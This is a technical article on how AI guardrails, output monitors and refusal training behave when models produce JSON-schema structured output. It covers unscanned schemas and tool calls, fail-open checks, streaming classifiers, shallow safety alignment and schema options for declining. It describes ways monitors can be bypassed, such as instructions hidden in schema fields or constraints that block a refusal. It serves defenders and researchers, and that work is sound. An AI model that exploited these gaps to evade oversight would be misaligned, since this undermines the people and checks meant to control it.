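Some of Microsoft's newer tools do cover definitions. Its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit includes a scanner that, according to Microsoft, can detect suspicious tool definitions before the model receives them. The toolkit is also adopting a specification with a checkpoint just before each model call, where Microsoft says a policy can inspect the full context. agentgateway (2026) lists messages, context and tool definitions as the inputs to that checkpoint. But the application has to supply these inputs, so the policy still can't inspect the schema if the developer leaves it out.

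Google's equivalent is Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, it screens the prompts and responses of calls to Gemini models, but Google doesn't specify whether a response schema or a tool definition counts as part of the prompt. A separate integration screens tool calls and responses for Google's MCP servers. Google also warns that if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, the platform processes the request without screening it.

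A monitor may read the schema even if this isn't documented. If the guardrail supports a list of blocked words, a developer can test this by adding a harmless made-up word to the list and placing it in one field of the request at a time.

### Anthropic's added prompt and separate cache

The gap may not exist in every service. Anthropic's adds a system prompt that explains the required output format, which makes the format part of the ordinary input text. An input classifier would receive that explanation if it reads the assembled prompt, but not if it reads only the developer's messages. Anthropic's documentation on structured output doesn't specify which text its classifiers receive.

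Anthropic warns that the wording of a schema can lead to a refusal. A field that asks for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal in the category `reasoning_extraction`, and Anthropic advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead. Le's instructional field name is close to the kind Anthropic advises against.

So at least one of Claude's safeguards responds to requests contained in a schema. The warning doesn't specify which one. The model might refuse after reading the added prompt, or a classifier might react to the input or to the output as it is generated. The warning also covers only one kind of harm, so it is weak evidence about classifiers for other kinds.

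Anthropic caches each compiled schema separately from the messages, for up to 24 hours after the schema's last use. Cached schemas don't get the same protections for health information as prompts and responses, so Anthropic tells developers to keep patient data out of field names, allowed values, fixed values and text patterns. Anthropic's *API and data retention* applies the same restriction to strict tools.

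This rule concerns storage, and Anthropic's classifiers could still read the whole schema when the request arrives. But the rule does show that a protection for "prompts and responses" may not extend to schemas, even within one company. Anyone auditing a monitor that covers "the prompt" should ask the provider whether that includes the schema.

### Checking the prompt and schema together

The remedy is to give the monitor the same material as the model. Before each model call, the application combines the messages and the schema into one text, which the monitor evaluates. This text should include the schema's field names, descriptions, allowed values and patterns, and the definitions of any available tools. Microsoft similarly argues for giving classifiers more context, because they often receive only isolated text, with no information about which tool is about to run.

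Checking the schema separately would take less compute, because the help desk sends the same one with every message, but it would miss problems that arise only when the schema and message are combined. Suppose the help desk forbids guesses about customers' health, but a developer copies part of a clinic's form and leaves in a required field called `health_condition`. The field is normal for a clinic, and the customer's message is an ordinary complaint about a bill. Only a check that reads both can detect that the model must state a medical condition for someone who never mentioned one.

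The combined text should still label its parts. Microsoft says its guardrails perform better when they can distinguish system input, user input and the assistant's output. A monitor that reads schemas probably needs similar labels, because an instruction in a field description comes from the developer and may deserve a different judgement from the same words in a customer's message.

Longer checks take more time and cost more money. In AWS's example, which applied a single topic filter to 39 characters, the guardrail took 240 of the 721 milliseconds, assuming both figures use the same unit. Slow checks can also time out. agentgateway waits ten seconds for Fiddler's answer and then, by default, rejects the request. If the developer has chosen to let requests through when the check fails, the model receives an unscreened request.

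An application can reduce this checking by screening each schema once, storing the result, and reserving the joint check for sensitive uses. The stored result must be tied to the schema's full text. Anthropic can safely reuse a grammar after a description changes because the permitted output is the same, but the application must screen the schema again because the new description may be a new instruction.

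A schema may also be too long for a monitor to check in one pass. *responseJsonSchema expands json schema, making token size reach 100x its normal size*, a post by ahmednfwela on Google's developer forum, describes a schema of 148,059 characters that the Gemini service counted as 8,113,056 tokens, about 55 per character. The limit was 1,048,576 tokens. ahmednfwela suspected that the service had replaced every reference to a shared definition with a full copy. If so, a monitor that reads the compact schema sees far less text than the model would, and one that reads the expanded version may exceed its own input limit. Splitting the text makes it fit, but then no single check covers both the prompt and the whole schema. Microsoft reports that an optional defence that encodes documents before the model reads them can also push large documents past the input limit.

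The hardest part is judging what the combined text means. A schema for a content moderation tool might list "hate", "violence" and "self-harm" as allowed labels. A classifier trained on chat could mistake those words for signs of a harmful request, when they are options for labelling someone else's text.

False alarms under structured output may already be a problem. In *Azure OpenAI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Adriaan (2024) described using a model to extract data from documents. Azure's content filter rarely triggered when the schema was written in the prompt. After the schema moved to its own field in the request, the filter flagged most completions, including one from a brochure of travel rates, supposedly for sexual content. The post has no answer and concerns a 2024 model, so the cause is unknown. Still, a developer who adds schemas to a monitor's input should measure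 false alarms on ordinary structured requests before letting the monitor block anything.

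## Output monitors and text the model did not choose

An unread schema can be a problem even for an output monitor, which reads the model's answer. The monitor may receive a structured answer with parts missing, and even the full text doesn't show which words the model chose and which the grammar required.

### Three ways to present a ticket

Amazon's guardrail receives the help desk's ticket, `{"category":"billing","summary":"Charged twice in May."}`, as one string if the ticket is the model's reply, but skips it if the model files it through a tool call. A developer can add the sample code from AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, which sends each string in the tool call to the guardrail, so that "billing" and "Charged twice in May." are checked separately.

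| What the monitor receives | What it loses |
|---|---|
| The whole JSON string | No content, but nearly half the characters are the same in every ticket |
| Each value separately | The field names and the link between fields |
| Ordinary text blocks only | The whole ticket, if it is a tool call |

If the model had filed the double charge under "technical", a monitor that reads each value separately couldn't detect that the ticket was in the wrong queue, because neither value is wrong by itself. The monitor also needs the field names. If the help desk adds an address to its tickets, "12 Mill Lane" is public information under `branch_address` but personal data under `home_address`. AWS's sample code also checks only string values, so it skips numbers, lists and nested objects unless the developer extends it.

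The whole string keeps the names and the links, but it doesn't look like the chat that developers usually train and test monitors on. JSON also changes the text, for example by writing a line break as a backslash and the letter "n", so the application should decode the values before the check.

A monitor can look more accurate than it is if it reads only text blocks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a test in which two text-only guard models were given 300 requests in image form: 100 harmful, 100 harmless but hard to tell from harmful ones, and 100 ordinary. The test software dropped the images before calling the guards, and both guards let all 300 requests through. When the same guards received text, they blocked harmful requests 87 and 80 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. Testing only harmful images would have suggested that the guards were inaccurate, but their identical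 verdict on harmless ones showed that the content never reached them. Likewise, a monitor that skips tool calls will never raise a false alarm on one, which could be mistaken for high accuracy.

Configuration can open the same gap. Microsoft's Foundry platform lets an agent's guardrail completely override the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks user input and final output for violence but has no such control for tool calls, so the platform does not scan the calls or the content they carry.

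A better form for most monitors is probably a decoded list that puts each value next to its full field name, sent as a single text:

```
category: billing
summary: Charged twice in May.
```

For a tool call, the list should also name the tool. This form keeps the links without the punctuation. It also needs only one guardrail call per ticket, whereas AWS's sample makes one per string.

### The authorship problem

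A good presentation shows the monitor what the ticket contains but not where the words came from. The same string can be the model's own judgement, a quotation from the input, or text that the schema required.

Moderation tools make this easy to see, because they have to describe the material they classify. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) asks a language model to classify a conversation and return one JSON object with four fields. `reasoning` states the key evidence in under 200 characters, `intent` and `content` are each 0 or 1, and `confidence` runs from 1 to 5. Now imagine a forum that uses a similar tool and enforces its format with a grammar. The word "harassment" could appear in the output for three different reasons:

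| Part of the output | Where "harassment" came from |
|---|---|
| `"label":"harassment"` | The model picked it from a list of labels |
| `"quote":"I reported harassment at work"` | The person who wrote the comment |
| `"harassment":false` | The schema, which uses it as a field name |

A monitor that reacts to the word would flag all three, although the last one indicates no harassment. Quoted abuse can also cause false alarms. If someone calls another user a "worthless idiot", a correct report may repeat the insult as evidence, and a monitor that treats the report as the model's own speech will flag it. Most of these false alarms would come from the comments the tool is meant to catch.

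The forum's developer might respond by exempting the evidence field from the check, but then the monitor would miss some harmful output. If the model invents an insult about a harmless commenter and writes it in that field, the monitor lets it through as a quotation. The tool can also make a serious mistake without using offensive words. If it gives an abusive comment a 0, the comment stays up, and a monitor that looks for harmful language won't flag the score.

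Text classifiers have long confused quoting words with using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examines systems that suppress replies to hate speech because the replies quote it, and finds that teaching the systems this distinction helps. Newer guard models may still have this weakness. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that even Qwen3Guard-8B, an industrial guard, may judge text by isolated keywords instead of context.

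Guards can also rely too much on the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that the harmful answers in typical datasets almost always show their harm at the very start, so a guard can score well from the prompt alone. On the forum, such a guard would flag the tool's verdict on any abusive comment, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

### Reading the answer together with the request

Quotations are easier to recognise when the monitor also has the input. A plain text search can show whether the words in the forum's `quote` field occur in the comment. If they don't, the model made them up or altered them. For looser summaries, the monitor needs a classifier that reads both the comment and the summary.

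Anthropic has built a monitor for chat that judges the response in the context of the conversation while the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe this exchange classifier, which replaced separate input and output classifiers, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They tested both designs by asking people to find jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get around the safeguards. The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, which is less than half the rate. The improvement is uncertain because only about four failures would be expected in 226,000 queries at the older rate, and because the two systems protected different models. But a later two-stage version had 5 failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the first exchange classifier, which makes the improvement more believable.

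The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair. In the two-stage version, a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system, which also reads the model's activations, refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use and added roughly 1% to compute. *PGuard* (2026) supports a similar arrangement: it scores every token and has a separate reasoning model for flagged content.

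This arrangement would suit the forum. The first stage could flag any abusive wording, and the stronger second stage could then read the comment, the schema and the output together to decide whether the tool was quoting. The savings would be smaller than in general chat because so much of a moderation tool's traffic contains abuse. The evidence comes from jailbreak tests, so it doesn't show how well an exchange classifier would recognise quotations in JSON.

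Even a monitor that reads everything cannot always tell whether the model chose the text. It can see in the schema that "harassment" was an allowed label, but not whether the mask removed a label the model preferred. Determining that requires a record made during decoding.

Claude can mark quotations by attaching citations to its answers, but Anthropic rejects requests that combine citations with a JSON response format, because citation blocks would interrupt the JSON. A developer can instead add a source field to the schema and check it against the input.

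### Checking an object before it is complete

Chat services often show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a monitor that checks only the finished reply may act after the user has read something harmful. Streaming guards judge the text as it appears. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial.

A streaming guard classifies text without access to what comes next. *FreoStream* (2026) links this to blocking sensitive but harmless text and to weaker protection against jailbreaks. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes the trade-off for ambiguous openings, where stopping early can interrupt a legitimate lesson and waiting for certainty can let dangerous instructions through.

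Training data adds to the difficulty. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that a label on a whole response doesn't show where the harm begins. Their method starts from such labels and gradually works out targets for individual tokens. For JSON, even labeling each field would help, because one bad value doesn't make the rest of the object harmful.

In JSON, a field's name always comes before its value, so a streaming monitor can identify the field it is reading. For example, the partial output `{"category":"billing","summary":"Charged tw` is enough to identify the text as the summary of a billing ticket, but not to determine how the summary ends or what any later field contains.

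The order of the fields therefore matters. If the forum's tool writes its evidence before its verdict, the monitor processes the quoted insult before the verdict condemning it. Putting the verdict first would help the monitor but could make the tool less accurate, because the model would have to choose a verdict before writing out the evidence. A descriptive field name such as `quoted_text` gives the monitor some context without changing the order, although Le's experiments suggest that renaming a field can also change the model's answer.

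Developers don't fully control the order of fields in the output. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. In its example, the schema lists `notes`, `name`, `email` and `age`, with only `name` and `email` required, and the output starts with those two. Marking every field as required preserves the schema's order.

How often the monitor checks also matters. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, a Bedrock agent applies its guardrail every 50 characters by default. The ticket is 56 characters long, so if the cut came after exactly 50, a monitor that judged each piece alone would have to evaluate `May."}`. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for complete sentences because verdicts on single tokens are unstable. In JSON, a complete field is probably the better unit, since a value such as "billing" isn't a sentence.

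A service can also hold text back until the check finishes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, the guardrail scans each chunk before releasing it, which adds delay. In asynchronous mode, the user receives chunks immediately, and the guardrail blocks later ones if it finds a problem. The user may already have seen inappropriate content by then, and the guardrail can't mask personal data in this mode.

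For most structured output, waiting until the end to check has little downside. The ticketing software can't use the object until the closing brace arrives, so the application can hold the ticket and check it then. Streaming checks are more useful for long objects that an application displays field by field. They also avoid generating the rest of a response that the monitor will block anyway.

### When a check stops the model midway

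Some providers stop generation themselves. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers can end a response while Claude is writing it. The response then has the stop reason `refusal` and usually includes the policy area that triggered the classifier.

If this happens at `"Charged tw`, the ticket has an open string and no closing brace, so it isn't valid JSON. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard partial output. Software that repairs broken JSON is risky here because it could close the string, add the brace, and produce a ticket with the summary "Charged tw". The schema accepts any text in that field, so the repaired ticket would pass a validity check.

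An application could easily fail to detect the stop. Anthropic returns a refusal with the status code for success, so a dashboard that counts errors won't show it, and batch jobs list it among the successful results. Broken JSON isn't a reliable sign of a refusal either, because a response that reaches its length limit can break off in the same way.

The application has to read the stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* notes that this value is empty when a stream starts and comes in a later event. A program that acts on each field as it arrives may therefore file the ticket before it receives the stop reason showing that a classifier stopped the response.

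Developers can have another Claude model take over after a refusal. With streaming, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so one reply can contain words from two models. Anthropic inserts a block that marks the boundary. The application should validate the combined object before using it. Anthropic doesn't pass unfinished tool calls to the fallback model, but they remain in the response, and the application must not run them. Without streaming, the fallback model starts afresh and the response omits the partial text.

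The `reasoning_extraction` refusals mentioned earlier could affect a harmless moderation tool. Anthropic lists a JSON field called `reasoning` as a common cause, and the moderation system described above has one, though only for brief evidence. Anthropic reports few false alarms in this category, but a developer running such a tool on Claude would be wise to call the field `evidence`.

### Why error rates from chat don't carry over

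Guard models learn from examples, most of which are chat. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that this can teach a guard to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is safe, without checking the rest. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set they examined, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts were refusals, and every refusal was labeled "unharmful".

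The researchers tested nine guards from six families and found the reliance widespread but uneven. It was weakest in two guards whose training data included more varied safe responses, such as explanations of a risk or offers of other help. Switching off a small set of internal components in the other seven reduced the resulting errors by about 79% on the main test set and left accuracy on ordinary responses about the same.

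Style can also change a guard's error rate. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote responses in different styles and ran four safety judges on them. For three of the judges, a narrative style raised the share of harmful responses they missed by 12 to 24 percentage points. All four did slightly better with bullet points. The rewriting had almost no effect on human judgements.

JSON differs from chat more than a bulleted list does, and a support ticket has few of the phrases a monitor may have learned to rely on. The monitor's error rate could rise or fall on structured data, so a developer should measure false alarms and misses again on that data, in the same form the monitor will receive.

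### Checks before and after a tool runs

When structured output controls a tool, a check on the final reply comes too late, because the tool may already have sent a message or paid a refund. AWS's guide to tool interactions recommends three checkpoints. Its sample code is for the Strands Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but the design would work with other toolkits.

**Before the model call**, the application checks incoming material, such as the user's message, retrieved documents and data from other agents. If the guardrail finds a problem, the model never receives the material. The sample code, however, checks only the text blocks of the latest user message.

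**Before the tool runs**, the application checks the arguments the model has written and cancels the call if the guardrail objects. AWS suggests this check can be lighter, using tool-specific rules, text patterns or a schema check. The sample applies the guardrail's input policies to these arguments, as it does to a user's message, so a developer whose input and output policies differ needs to choose which set fits.

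A rule at this point can avoid much of the authorship problem. If the help desk gives its model a refund tool, the application can reject any refund larger than the original charge. It doesn't need to know whether the model miscalculated the amount or copied it from the customer's message, because the refund would be wrong in either case.

**After the tool returns**, the application checks the result before the model reads it and replaces a flagged result with an error message. AWS considers this check most important for tools that bring in outside content, such as web search. The sample joins the result's text blocks and checks them together, which preserves more context than checking them separately, as it does with arguments. It skips any block that isn't text.

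Developers can assign a different guardrail to each tool, for example a strict content filter for web search and a personal data filter for customer records. These checks don't run when a help desk model returns a ticket as its reply, because there is no tool call to trigger them. If the help desk's software then reads the ticket and pays a refund, the developer has to build the same check into that software and run it before the payment.

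## Refusals when the format leaves no room for them

Unlike a monitor, refusal training works inside the model, and the refusals it produces are usually ordinary prose. Prose isn't valid JSON, so a strict JSON grammar blocks the refusal unless the system makes an exception. Refusal training has most of its effect at the start of the reply, so the constraint matters most there.

### Why refusals come first

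Developers teach models to refuse mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of refusals to harmful requests. In preference training, it becomes more likely to write the kind of reply that people or another model rated higher in comparisons.

Safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities mostly in the opening words of its response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and one of Google's Gemma models opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers also compared each model with its base version, which had no safety training, and found that the next-token probabilities differed far more in the first few tokens than later on.

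The share of harmful replies from the Llama base model fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when its answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has started to refuse tends to continue, with or without safety training, so safety training can make a model refuse by changing only how its answers start.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training tends to stop there. Supervised training raises the logarithm of *p*, the model's probability for each token of the example refusal. The strength of the push on that token's logit ℓ is

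$$\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial \ell} = 1 - p$$

Suppose a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of its reply, so the push is 0.95. After "Sorry, I can't help with", the same model might give "that" a probability of 0.98, so the push is only 0.02. Training on the later words barely changes the model because it could already predict them.

Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for both kinds of training, assuming the base model becomes nearly certain of every later token. Their measurements support a weaker claim. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum.

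### What deeper training has changed

Qi and colleagues also tried to extend the effect by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary requests and 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In a test that supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful reply, the share of harmful continuations fell from 51.5% to 2.9%. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

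Newer methods improve safety later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard preference training on three models. Staged training raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) pauses partway through a reply to insert the tokens that normally open the model's turn. This brings back the model's safety judgement and lets a service stop the reply at that point.

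Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth alone is enough, because a model can start to refuse and then fail to continue. They propose training the model to return to the refusal from any position, and a first version of this training improved robustness.

Shallow training is still common. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes it as a known property of current models. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before replying. The training mostly affects the assessment and the decision, and its effect fades during the reply.

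Reasoning models already write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models produce five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each line. Answers that shared the same reasoning agreed much more closely on whether to refuse than answers from different lines. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety policies, the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused. The reasoning in these models can therefore lead to a refusal well before the first word of the answer.

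### What a strict grammar does to a refusal

Suppose a customer asks the help desk to add another customer's home address to a ticket. In chat, the model might reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." But the ticket schema requires the first character to be an opening brace. If the model puts 98% of its probability on an apology and 2% on tokens that start with a brace, the first step has a constraint cost of 3.91 nats, and the finished ticket contains no trace of the apology.

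The model may still be able to refuse in the summary field, which accepts any text, by writing "Customer asked for another customer's address. Not provided." To do this, it must decline partway through the output, after JSON that looks like an ordinary ticket. A model whose safety training affects only the first few words of a reply is less likely to manage this than one with deeper training. However, the experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues used free text, so how much deeper training helps under a grammar is unknown.

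If the schema had only the category field, the model could write only "billing" or "technical". Safety training could not produce a refusal there, because the grammar allows no string that expresses one.

Unconstrained reasoning, such as Claude's, partly solves this problem. The model can work out that it should decline, but it still needs a way to say so in the answer. Optional tool calls make this easier because the model can decline in prose instead of calling the tool. A developer who forces a tool call removes that option.

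### Refusals that look like broken output

When a developer requests a format without enforcing it, refusals can show up as parsing errors. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label each prompt with its topic and several yes-or-no attributes in a fixed structure. They were building training data and didn't need the model to answer the prompts.

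The model returned valid labels for 192 of 200 prompts that human raters had also labeled. The other eight responses were refusals or messages encouraging the person to seek help, and all eight were to prompts among the 22 that the dataset marked as harmful and about self-harm. If the eight failures had been distributed at random among the 200 prompts, the chance of all of them falling within those 22 would have been about one in 170 million.

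| Group of prompts | Valid outputs | Share valid |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 192 of 200 | 96% |
| Harmful, about self-harm | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| About self-harm, harmless but easily mistaken for harmful | 19 of 19 | 100% |

Each failed answer ended normally before the length limit, so none was truncated. Lyu and Rahmani don't claim to know why the model declined. One plausible reason is that it responded as if a person in distress had written to it, although its task was only to describe the text.

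Although the overall validity rate here is 96%, a data pipeline that dropped the other 4% would lose more than a third of the harmful self-harm prompts, which are among the cases a safety dataset most needs. Anyone who collects structured labels should therefore count failures by topic and read a few before discarding any.

A strict grammar would have made all 200 outputs valid, as long as each one finished. That could have been an improvement, because correctly labeling a disturbing text does no harm. But it would also have hidden the eight cases from the developer, who can at least see that something happened when the format fails. Some of those eight labels might have been poor guesses by a model that would otherwise have declined.

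### Letting the refusal override the schema

The large providers keep that signal by making refusals an exception to the schema. Anthropic states that a refusal message takes precedence over the schema, and it gives the response the stop reason `refusal`. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field, also called `refusal`, so software can detect it without interpreting the text.

With OpenAI's service, the software has to check the refusal field before it reads the answer. The sample response OpenAI published at launch has refusal text, no content field, and a finish reason of `stop`, the same as for a completed answer. Software that checks only the finish reason would treat the refusal as a success and then find no ticket. In streaming, the refusal arrives as a separate event type, so a program that handles only ordinary output text receives nothing.

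Anthropic's documentation is less consistent. The guide to structured outputs describes the `refusal` stop reason as the sign that Claude has declined for safety reasons. The guide to streaming refusals attributes that stop reason to classifiers and says refusals written by the model arrive as standard text. A caller should check the stop reason first and then validate the object even if the stop reason isn't `refusal`. This catches refusals under either account, except when the model declines inside a valid object.

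Many programs respond to invalid JSON by resending the same request, which is a poor way to handle a refusal. Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse again, and that a conversation will keep producing refusals until the software removes or rewords the turn that caused the first one. At the help desk, one refused message could block every later ticket in that conversation. Retries can also cost money, because Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives partway through an answer and, in three policy categories, for one that arrives before any output.

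Neither provider explains how its decoder allows a refusal. One possible design is a grammar that accepts either an opening brace or a refusal as the first token. This would suit models that refuse in their first words, but a model that recognises a problem while writing the summary would have no way to refuse. If deeper training produces more of these late refusals, services will also need to allow refusals later in the output. Anthropic's classifiers can already stop a response midway, but the model doesn't control when they do.

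Developers who run an open model with their own constraint engine can't assume any such exception, so someone has to add the refusal to the grammar or handle it in the server.

If the calling software ignores an overriding refusal, the result is usually an obvious error, such as a missing field or text that won't parse. This is an advantage for safety. The main danger is that the software hides the error by repairing the text, filling in a default ticket or dropping the record.

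### Giving the schema a way to decline

A developer can also make declining a valid answer. The schema below lets the model return either a ticket or a short object that declines the request or passes it to a person.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "category": { "type": "string", "enum": ["billing", "technical"] },
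            "summary": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["category", "summary"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "reason": { "type": "string" },
            "outcome": { "type": "string", "enum": ["declined", "needs_human"] }
          },
          "required": ["reason", "outcome"],
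          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The outer `result` field is needed because OpenAI doesn't allow a choice between objects at the top level. Using two separate objects is better than adding a `declined` value to the original ticket, because the ticket would still require a category and the model would have to make one up.

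For input that doesn't fit the task, OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a fixed sentence, since it may otherwise invent content to fill the schema. A value that names the outcome is clearer than an empty one, because a blank summary could mean that the model declined, that it had nothing to report, or that a length limit closed the field early.

The best evidence on refusal options comes from *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions in which every answer was harmful. Several models that refused a question in open form complied with the multiple-choice version. When the researchers replaced the harmful answers with harmless ones, detailed unsafe responses fell to 2% or less in the four models they checked. The multiple-choice format alone therefore doesn't explain the problem,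 and developers should review the values a schema offers as well as its structure.

The researchers then added a fifth answer, "I refuse to answer", to the English questions. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from each model.

| Model | Without the refusal option | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
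| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Adding a one-line decline option to the prompt removed most of the unsafe answers for five of the six models. For GPT-4o, a safety instruction in the system prompt worked equally well, and each method lowered the rate of unsafe answers to 1.3%. The two are easy to combine, and a developer who adds a decline option should probably also tell the model when to use it.

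Llama-3.1-8B chose the refusal option only 2.0% of the time. In another 33.3% of cases it refused in its own words, which was possible because Chen and colleagues set the format through the prompt and didn't enforce it with a grammar. A strict grammar would have blocked those refusals, and the study can't show whether the model would then have chosen the refusal option or a harmful answer.

Giving the model a way to decline within the schema may not be enough, because masking leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted answers unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model given a bad request puts 90% of its probability on an apology, 9% on starting a ticket and 1% on starting the decline object. Masking rules out the apology, so the chance of a ticket rises to 90% and the chance of declining to only 10%, although the same model would refuse nine times out of ten in chat.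 The decline option helps only if the model has learned to prefer it to the other permitted answers.

The study's scoring also doesn't transfer directly to a field with fixed values. Chen and colleagues didn't count a bare option letter as unsafe, because they were looking for answers that endorsed or explained a harmful choice. Under that rule, almost nothing in a field that permits only letters would count as unsafe. But software might act on the letter, so a developer needs a stricter definition of "unsafe" for such fields.

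Software that receives a decline value has to check which object it received before doing anything else, and `needs_human` is useful only if a person reads that queue. If the software ignores the value, the failure can be silent because the object is valid and the parser reports no error. A poorly written program may then convert the unfamiliar outcome into a default category. A refusal that overrides the schema is more likely to stop such a program. A developer who uses a decline value should still handle the provider's own refusal signal, because the model or a classifier may bypass the schema anyway.

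### Training models to refuse in the format

If a model doesn't use the option to refuse, more training may help. In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

On 60 new harmful questions, unsafe answers fell from 65% to zero. On 60 new harmless ones, the model refused none, and its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. With only 60 harmful questions, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 5%.

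The harmless examples were essential. In an earlier run that trained only on refusals, the model began to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too, apparently because it had learned to treat the format as the warning sign. Similarly, a help desk that trained its model only on tickets it should decline could end up with a model that declines ordinary billing complaints.

The wording of the refusals matters as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a training set into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that followed. They trained four base models on different combinations and then tested them on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of these questions were:

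| Form of the training refusals | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| Stock statement first, then the reason | 39% |
| Reason first, stock statement last | 60% |
| Reason only | 71% |

Removing the stock statement from the training refusals had little effect on safety. The model still went along with 2% of harmful requests on one test, but the rate rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock statement leads models to rely on surface features of a request.

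The word `declined` in a JSON field is about as formulaic as a stock apology, so training on that value alone could cause similar false refusals. This is one argument for putting `reason` before `outcome` in the help desk's schema and for training on reasons that name the specific problem. The experiment used prose, so this is a guess until someone tests it on structured output.

The refusals also need to fit the grammar. The multiple-choice questions in the pilot by Chen and colleagues seem to have had no refusal option, so the model would have learned to refuse outside the listed answers. A strict grammar would block those refusals. A help desk that enforces its schema should train on refusals written as complete objects in that schema, so that the learned refusal starts with tokens the grammar allows.

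Training changes how often the model uses a means of refusal that the schema or the provider already supplies, but it gives the calling software no new signal. If training makes refusals more frequent, software that ignores them will miss more of them. An application can also break when its provider releases a model version trained to decline more readily, because software that rarely encountered the refusal value may suddenly receive it hundreds of times a day.

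### Answering the safe part of a request

Sometimes the best response falls between a full answer and a refusal. In 2025, OpenAI researchers introduced safe-completion training, which rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits. Lyu and Rahmani group this method with others that build written rules into the training signal, and note that a language model still judges whether each reply follows the rules.

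This approach suits structured output because a partial answer can be valid JSON. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and also wants the home address of the employee who handled the order. Declining the whole request would delay a legitimate refund. The model can instead file this ticket under the original schema:

`{"category":"billing","summary":"Charged twice in May. Requests a refund."}`

The ticket stays within the grammar and contains nothing harmful. The model can write it because the summary is free text, which leaves room for a partial answer. A field with fixed values doesn't, so the developer still needs to include a value for declining.

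A partial answer looks complete, so neither the parser nor a monitor that reads only the ticket can detect that the model left something out. The developer could add a required list called `omitted`, which would be empty in an ordinary ticket and here would contain "request for an employee's address". The software would then have to show that list to whoever handles the ticket, or send tickets with a non-empty list to a person. Otherwise, whoever handles the ticket will see a routine refund and won't know that the customer was trying to find out where an employee lives.

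## Representation-level alignment and what the mask leaves of it

Some safety methods work deeper in the model than refusal training, on its activations. A mask edits the next-token scores but never the activations, so methods that only read activations are mostly immune to it. The mask can still interfere with methods that change activations, because they affect the output only through those scores.

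### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, usually thousands, by adjusting the previous layer's list and mixing in information from earlier tokens. The last layer's list for the latest token determines the logits. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers.

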